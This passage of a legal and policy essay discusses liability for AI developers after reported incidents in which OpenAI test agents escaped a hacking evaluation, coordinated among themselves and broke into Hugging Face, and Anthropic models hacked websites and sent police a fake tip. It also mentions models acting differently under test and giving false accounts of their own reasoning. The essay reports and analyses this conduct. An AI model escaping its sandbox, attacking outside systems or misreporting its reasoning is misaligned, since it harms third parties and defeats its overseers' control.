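OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Those signals make it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. When the tests resumed on 7 July, people at OpenAI knew that agents had got onto the internet without permission and had taken over an internal service. They could not have known that Hugging Face would be next, but a court hearing a negligence claim would usually ask only whether they could have foreseen this kind of harm.

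However, the people who saw the warnings could not always act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise at the time that agents had found a way to communicate with each other, or why this mattered. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. The employee who advised against stopping the test on 27 June may have made a reasonable judgement about a single alert. A manager who had set up a system in which such alerts did not reach the right people would be easier to blame.

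A company can sometimes be held responsible even if no single employee knew all the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a US appeals court let a jury combine what different employees of a bank had known. Other courts have been reluctant to do this when the prosecution must prove intent, because combining what several innocent employees knew does not show that any of them intended a crime.

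### Who was in control?

Commentators disagreed about how much the agents had done by themselves. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to talk of an AI "going rogue" because it shifts blame away from the company. He pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that people chose to turn the safeguards off. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, called the attack almost entirely self-directed. He compared OpenAI to someone who shuts a student in a room, tells him to be as bad as he can, leaves for the weekend and comes back to find him gone.

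Both descriptions can be true, because they concern different decisions. The agents picked the target and planned the attack without human direction. People decided to test hacking ability, to reduce the safeguards and to continue after the earlier warnings. In Shea-Blymyer's comparison, we would examine the actions of both the student and the person who left for the weekend.

OpenAI's ignorance of how its models work affects the answers surprisingly little. A developer can monitor a hacking test without knowing how a model's weights produce a plan. OpenAI itself concludes that the safeguards on its released products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It left those safeguards off because a model that refuses to hack will look less capable than it is. That justifies letting the model try to hack, but it is a much weaker reason for not monitoring its attempts.

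OpenAI would still have a defence to a negligence claim. It had isolated the test, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Hugging Face also had weaknesses, which it has since corrected. Measuring a model's dangerous abilities also helps a developer decide what protection the public needs, and OpenAI says its new controls slow down its research. A court would have to weigh that burden against the risk, as in Hand's formula, but it would assess the risk as it looked on 7 July, after agents had already got out once.

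### If an employee had done it

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, writes in a passage quoted by eNCA that if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI "would be liable for the employee's wrongful conduct". The law treats an agent that does the same thing very differently.

Employers normally have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But this rule applies only when an employee has done something wrong, and the law does not treat an AI agent as capable of wrongdoing. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that OpenAI itself was at fault, or find some other basis for a claim. A company that replaced a human security tester with an AI agent might be less liable for the same break-in.

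Weil's comparison slightly overstates how reliably employers are held liable, since they may escape liability when an employee acts purely for his own ends. An employee who burgled another firm to cheat in a test set by his employer would be hard to classify. But Weil's main point is hard to answer. Employers cannot look inside an employee's head and trace the origin of a decision, and nobody thinks this should excuse them. They are liable because they choose the work, supervise it and benefit from it, as OpenAI did with its agents. If anything, the argument is stronger for agents, because an employee is also deterred by the risk of losing his job or going to prison, while with an agent only the company has anything to lose.

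### Criminal and civil cases

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case against a developer would succeed. He told AFP that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he defined as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" when it built or prompted the system. Recklessness more usually means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and under that less demanding test, the warnings of May and June might help a prosecutor.

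The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is harder to apply. As Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, it covers a person who accesses a computer "intentionally". OpenAI intended its models to hack, but only inside the test. Unless a prosecutor could show that somebody meant them to reach outside computers, there would be no crime under the Act, even though the log contains thousands of steps that look deliberate.

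Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah sees two approaches a court could take in a civil case. It could hold a developer strictly liable when its agent breaks out and does damage, or it could ask whether the developer was negligent or the break-in was an accident nobody could have foreseen. The dates in OpenAI's report would probably take up most of the argument in a negligence case, but would hardly matter under strict liability.

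Calo thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of any legal precedent, but that later defendants could not. Proving that such an incident was foreseeable, he said, "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen." He spoke in early August, before OpenAI published its technical report. The report weakens any claim by OpenAI that its incident was the first, because its own agents had already caused a similar incident in May.

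### How far does the warning reach?

Anthropic has also disclosed incidents from its testing. By the end of July it had revealed that three of its models had broken into three different websites. In October it disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

The fake tip complicates Calo's prediction. After July 2026, any developer should foresee that an agent in a hacking test might attack an outside company. A false report to the police is a different kind of harm, and less obviously foreseeable. A court could hold that the developer should have foreseen that agents might do something harmful outside the test. But the more broadly a court describes what a developer should have foreseen, the fewer accidents remain unforeseeable, and a broad enough description would make negligence very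 like strict liability.

Courts have an easier task when a company intends the public to see what its AI produces. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries it shows users at the top of search results. OpenAI never meant its agents to encounter Hugging Face, so unlike Google, it can deny having authorised what they did.

### The victim did not sue

On 31 July Delangue said that Hugging Face would not take legal action "at this time". Two days later he told CBS News that policymakers needed to think about the legal framework for this new kind of risk. He may have had sensible business reasons not to sue. OpenAI was helping with the investigation and had given Hugging Face special access to its models, which Hugging Face could use to defend its own systems. Any company that depends on the large AI developers would hesitate before taking one of them to court.

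Steamboat passengers also seldom sued, although the 1838 law had made it easier for them to win. Whatever the legal rule, liability does little to make anyone more careful if victims don't sue and nobody else brings the case.

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, which allows civil suits. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Its complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to restrain hundreds of agents that the company knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

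LASST relies on California's new ban on arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer of the agents. This avoids a problem that will arise in many later cases, where one company builds a model, another deploys it, and each blames the other.

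The ban may help LASST less than it hopes, because removing one defence does not prove the rest of the claim. The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system or causes access to it, so LASST would have to show that OpenAI knew enough. That is presumably why LASST stresses the earlier warnings. The ban is also written for cases in which an AI system has allegedly caused harm "to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI may argue that LASST is the wrong plaintiff.

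In November California brought its own case over the attack. A state can sue in the public interest even when the victim would rather not. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. Other developers have certainly had incidents, and the complaint may deserve an answer, but it is not a reason to think that OpenAI took enough care.

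### The administration's answer: existing law

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that would be strict liability, which goes well beyond what most American courts would now impose on a developer. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

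Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also thinks it is too early for new legislation. In a speech on 25 September he refused to treat agents as independent actors and argued, much as Cools had, that describing them as people helps to shield companies. He said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

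Ferguson's comparison works for a company that tells an agent to hack a rival. It works less well for OpenAI, which told its agents to solve a test, not to break into another company. Calling the agent a tool rules out blaming the agent, but it does not settle whether its owner was at fault. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning is using a tool but may have done nothing wrong.

The White House has also asked companies for promises. On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment to safety measures that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the fake police tip, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm. An injured company cannot enforce a moral promise, although Zweifel-Keegan thinks the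 FTC could act against a developer that broke a public commitment.

### What Congress might change

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who disagrees with the White House on this, held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. He argued that AI systems are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage. A year earlier, he and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and so settle a question on which American courts still disagree. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) compares AI systems to a defective toy car.

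His newer bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, is the AI Agent Accountability Act. The fullest account of its terms is in Chinese, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a title that means roughly "US senators push AI agent liability bill to prevent malicious automated attacks". The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make two groups liable, in both civil and criminal cases:

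- operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage
- developers who fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking, and who know or should know that their agent is capable of it

A developer that had run an evaluation of hacking ability could hardly deny that the second part of the bill's test was met. In OpenAI's case, the parties would argue about whether its precautions were reasonable. The bill therefore closes the gap over intention that Zweifel-Keegan describes, but the court would still face the ordinary problem of deciding how much care is enough.

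The words "should know" are more troubling in a criminal law. They would let a court convict a developer who did not realise what its agent could do, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison. The steamboat law also punished deadly negligence with prison, but Taylor's jury could compare him with other skilled engineers. Developers have been testing agents like these for only a short time, and there is no settled practice to compare them with.

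Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further in civil cases. Her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, those who are not the developer's customers, to sue, and would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). As a third party, Hugging Face would need to show only that the agents had harmed it and how much the harm had cost, without finding out what OpenAI's staff had known in May.

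Other proposals for strict liability are narrower. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, suggested it for serious physical injury or death (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He also proposed letting people sue developers under the hacking law when an agent attacks them. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply strict liability to the most powerful systems if they cause a catastrophe. The institute argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because the evidence about design and training stays inside a few laboratories. This is a good argument, but it applies equally to smaller harms. For example, Hugging Face learned about the warnings of May and June only because OpenAI chose to publish them.

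| Rule | What someone would have to prove against the developer | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Usually carelessness or a defect; for federal hacking crimes, intention | Uncertain |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Inadequate precautions, and that the developer knew or should have known the agent could hack | Depends on whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable |
| Ohm's strict liability proposal | That the agent's cyberattack caused serious injury or death | Not covered |
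| Future of Life Institute's model bill | That a very powerful system caused a catastrophe | Probably not covered |
| Trahan's draft | That the system caused the harm | Probably covered |

A different Senate draft could remove some existing law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also to override state AI laws. If the override covered California's ban on defendants blaming the machine, OpenAI and others could use that argument again. The effect would depend largely on whether "AI laws" meant only laws written for AI or also the general state laws under which people sue for negligence.

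Some bills aim to prevent harm or make it easier to trace. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the act would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems. This would not have helped much on 27 June, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but saw no need to. Wiener argued in 1960 that people who can stop a machine must also know when to stop it.

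Another bill, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, calls for federal standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and, in Gottheimer's words, "know exactly who's behind them" (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Every rule in the table depends on knowing who is behind an agent, because a victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the agents did, but it learned whose they were when OpenAI contacted it.

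## Would being able to explain AI systems make their developers more accountable?

Many philosophers and lawmakers expect developers to become easier to hold to account once they can explain how their systems reach a result. This is reasonable, because accountability, as Bovens defines it, includes a duty to explain one's conduct. But a developer may be able to explain its own conduct without being able to explain how its model works, or the other way round. OpenAI, for example, cannot explain how its models' weights produced a plan to break into Hugging Face, but it could still publish a dated account of what its staff saw and decided.

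### Who owes whom an explanation

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that AI systems should be explainable because only people can be responsible, and to be responsible they have to know what they are doing. Aristotle included the instrument a person uses among the things they can be ignorant of. Suppose a judge lengthens a prison sentence because a program rated the defendant likely to reoffend. If she has no idea how the program arrived at the rating, in a sense she does not know what she is doing. She also fails the defendant, who is entitled to ask why the sentence was lengthened.

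Coeckelbergh wants the judge who uses a program, rather than the program itself, to explain the decision. When people explain themselves, they leave out most of the causes and pick what the other person needs to know. He therefore asks only that systems be transparent enough for someone to give this kind of explanation, and suggests asking the people affected what they would like explained. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* builds on his work and argues that it is also worth meeting our demands for answers from some devices themselves. That is risky with current models because their explanations can be false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described carrying a 1, which it had not done.

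One of Coeckelbergh's examples is the pilot of a Boeing 737 MAX who cannot tell why the aircraft keeps pushing its nose down. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The software that pushed the nose down was ordinary code that Boeing's engineers could explain, but Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The example is fair because Coeckelbergh means his argument to cover all automation, but those pilots needed Boeing to tell them something it already knew.

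Investigators need explanations too, because it is hard to prevent a second accident without knowing the cause of the first. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, broke up over the sea near Elba. Engineers modified the parts they thought might have failed, and flights resumed in March. Another Comet broke up in April. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank and imitated thousands of flights by pumping water in and out of the cabin until the metal split from fatigue. An AI developer that corrects a fault without knowing its cause also risks seeing it recur. Anthropic, for example, found that a remedy for blackmail by an AI model worked much less well outside the blackmail test.

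### Tests instead of explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that in medicine, a system's accuracy should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanisms nobody knew, and many accepted theories of disease have turned out to be wrong. London would therefore choose a system that has proved reliable at a defined task over a less accurate one that doctors can understand.

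A convincing explanation can even be dangerous. In the 1980s many doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack and had irregular heartbeats. Irregular beats were a sign of higher risk, and the drugs suppressed them, so it seemed that the drugs should save lives. It took a trial to show that this explanation was wrong. Of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 (8.3%) died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) who took a placebo.

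Drug approval also makes companies accountable without requiring them to know how a drug works. A company has to say what the drug is for and how it will measure success, then show the results to a regulator that can block its sale. If the company hides a bad result, it can be held responsible for that specific act. The developer of the prescription system could do much the same by comparing errors in pharmacies that use the system with errors in pharmacies that do not.

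Trials like those for drugs would work less well for a chatbot. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. Its developer may replace it before a long trial ends, and the model may behave better during the trial because it detects that it is being tested. Even drug trials miss rare dangers, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale.

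### "Nobody can explain it" as an excuse

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that people can always understand a software system in terms of its purpose, design and results, because somebody chose to build it and decided that it was fit for use. He thinks systems often become black boxes because those who run them have the power to keep others from examining them.

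On this argument, if a patient asks why the developer of the prescription system ran 1,000 tests when it needed 30,000, the developer cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody understands neural networks, because it chose how many tests to run. It should also be able to explain where the training data came from, which faults it knew about and who approved the launch. If it cannot, it probably kept poor records.

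Even with full access to the model, Lindsey's team at Anthropic could not explain its mechanisms for most of the prompts they tried, so Kroll goes too far when he adds that a system's mechanisms can always be explained. A chatbot's purpose is also harder to state than that of a program that reads prescriptions. But the chatbot's developer can still say why it released something with so many uses, and what it did about the uses it could not test.

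Sometimes there is nobody to give these answers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that certain arrangements of people, machines and institutions make accountability impossible unless the arrangements themselves change. They drew up 20 questions, each to detect one such condition, and found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked a volunteer online. That agent had a made-up human identity, and the volunteer could not have learned who owned it even from a perfect account of its mechanism.

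### A double standard?

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues asked in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) whether people expect more of machines than of each other. We accept a judge's reasons without asking her to describe the activity of her neurons, although people are often wrong about why they did something. In a 2005 Swedish experiment, researchers showed people pairs of photographs, asked them to pick the more attractive face, and secretly swapped some of the pictures before asking for their reasons. Participants missed about three-quarters of the swaps and explained choices they had not made. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should have to give only the kind of reasons we accept from people.

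A good reply to this is that a lawyer can question a judge and a higher court can overrule her. Giving a reason in public also commits her to following it in the next similar case or saying what is different. A model that gives a reason to one user is under no such pressure when it answers the next, and nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it. This justifies asking for something extra when a machine decides, but that could be a person who has to defend the decision and can lose their job over it.

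That person will sometimes need to know more than the machine's answer. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* quotes Filippo Santoni de Sio's view that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps, but argues that when a system advises people, it often matters a great deal whether they can see its reasons. If a hospital system rates a patient as low-risk, a doctor who sees only the rating has little basis for questioning it. If she also sees that the system relied on his having no earlier illnesses, she can notice that he has the symptoms of a heart attack.

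Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more willing to rely on the user's judgement. In their example, a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard sees on the video that the man has no weapon and does nothing, without needing to know why the system was wrong. This works because the guard can check the answer independently and has time to do so. Wood and Rebera recognise that there may be nobody able to stop an autonomous weapon that makes the same error, and they describe good judgement as a finite resource. An employer who uses it up on hundreds of routine checks a day should expect it to fail.

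### Do explanations change whom people blame?

Explanations could also make developers *less* accountable. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect this from explanations produced after a decision, such as a message telling a loan applicant which part of her application counted most. First, a machine that seems to give reasons may also seem to deserve blame, which would draw attention away from its developers. Second, if the applicant is told that a higher income would have got her the loan, the refusal may look like her own doing, although she had no control over the model. Developers decide what such messages contain, so they could use them to shift blame on purpose.

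That paper presented an argument but no experiments. A year later, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reported three experimental studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, 209 Americans read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. Some read no explanation, some read that she lacked the necessary experience, and others read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

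The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much participants blamed any party. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the machine. In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital system that made Taylor wait eight hours with symptoms of a heart attack. Participants blamed the hospital considerably more if she died. How much they blamed the developer depended more on whether the system's reason was sexist.

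Lima and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that explanations help to identify who is responsible. The results also allow a more favourable reading. Participants blamed the developer more when an explanation revealed that it had built a sexist system, and a real applicant might never learn this without an explanation. A real system's explanation is unlikely to reveal sexism so openly, however. The explanations in the studies were one sentence long, and the first study could reliably detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one. There was little sign that explanations shifted blame onto the machine, a risk raised in the earlier paper.

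More recent experiments have tested how people divide blame when generative AI does harm, but not how explanations affect that blame. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. The story had no developer to blame, which may have raised the AI's score.

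Mock jurors were much less inclined to blame the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), only 97 of 389 responses gave the AI system any share of the legal fault. One participant gave it 65% and put no separate blame on the company in the story, saying the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion." When participants reassigned the AI's share in a second round, they gave more of it to the victim or the user than if they had divided it in proportion to everyone else's existing shares.

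This could cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a juror puts 40% of the fault on the victim, 30% on the developer and 30% on the AI. An AI system cannot pay, so the court has to divide its share between the other two. If it does this in proportion to their fault, the victim's share rises to 40/70, or 57%, and in many American states a victim who is more than half to blame gets nothing. A developer therefore benefits when people blame its machine, even if nobody takes the idea of suing a machine seriously.

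### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law already gives people some right to an explanation, though the courts have not taken it to mean a full account of the mechanism. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, under data protection law, that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company can work that out by altering the inputs and running the model again, even if it does not know what happens inside. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

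Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or basic rights. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right. Most medical devices are not on the list, so a patient who got the wrong dose probably could not use this right.

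The duty also falls on the operator, not the developer. A bank that turns down an applicant has to explain how it used the model's score, but the company that trained the model has no duty to the applicant under this article.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for these high-risk uses, including the article that defines them, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its original date, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before the definition takes effect.

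### Logs and incident reports

Investigators can answer many questions about an accident from a good log. After a wrong dose, the log would contain the prescription image, the model version, the dose the model read and any change a pharmacist made. An investigator could run the image again, try it on older versions and look for other patients on the same drug. They could not tell from the log why the model misread a 5 as a 50, but they could tell whether the developer or the pharmacy had let the error through. However, investigators cannot always tell from a log whose machine was acting, as Hugging Face discovered.

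Incident reports let developers learn from each other's failures, if people are willing to file them. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they report an accidental violation within ten days, they can usually avoid a penalty. Regulators give up some punishment in exchange for information they might not otherwise get. Liability has the opposite effect, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to write down as little as possible.

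Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but it defines those incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the incident fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. So an agent that breaks into another company's computers might not qualify.

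In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the July break-in and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, 2026). Later that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to ask AI companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting and whether safety testing before release should be compulsory (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

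### METR's audit of Anthropic

Outside auditors can check a developer's statements even if the developer doesn't publish everything. The best test of this so far is an assessment by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

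Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say what kinds of evidence were missing.

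Even so, the audit revealed something Anthropic had not told the public. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research a great deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic sounded less certain in the unpublished version. In it, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and judged this more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

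The missing evidence is a case of secrecy, the first of Burrell's three kinds of opacity. Anthropic knows what it removed, and better interpretability would not restore it. Some of the opacity is also real ignorance, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure what to make of it. An outsider who read the full version might be just as unsure, but outsiders cannot currently tell whether they would agree with METR, because Anthropic alone has decided to withhold the evidence.

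Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help other companies do the same, which is what worries METR's readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. However, the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and nobody outside the company can judge how much each motive contributed.

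On 15 October, three weeks before METR published this assessment, Anthropic had announced an arrangement with somewhat better terms. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (roughly, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"; Сизов, 2026) sets out the conditions. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. In the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

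Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for authorities that can order a bank to change what it does. METR can ask questions and publish its opinion, but it cannot impose consequences, and it has access only because Anthropic allows it.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that reasons for not publishing the evidence do not justify refusing to show it to a committee in confidence, and gave Anthropic until 11 December to send a copy. European courts handle trade secrets similarly, examining a credit agency's data before deciding what the customer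 can see. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would force the company to hand over what it knows, whether or not anyone can yet explain how its models work.
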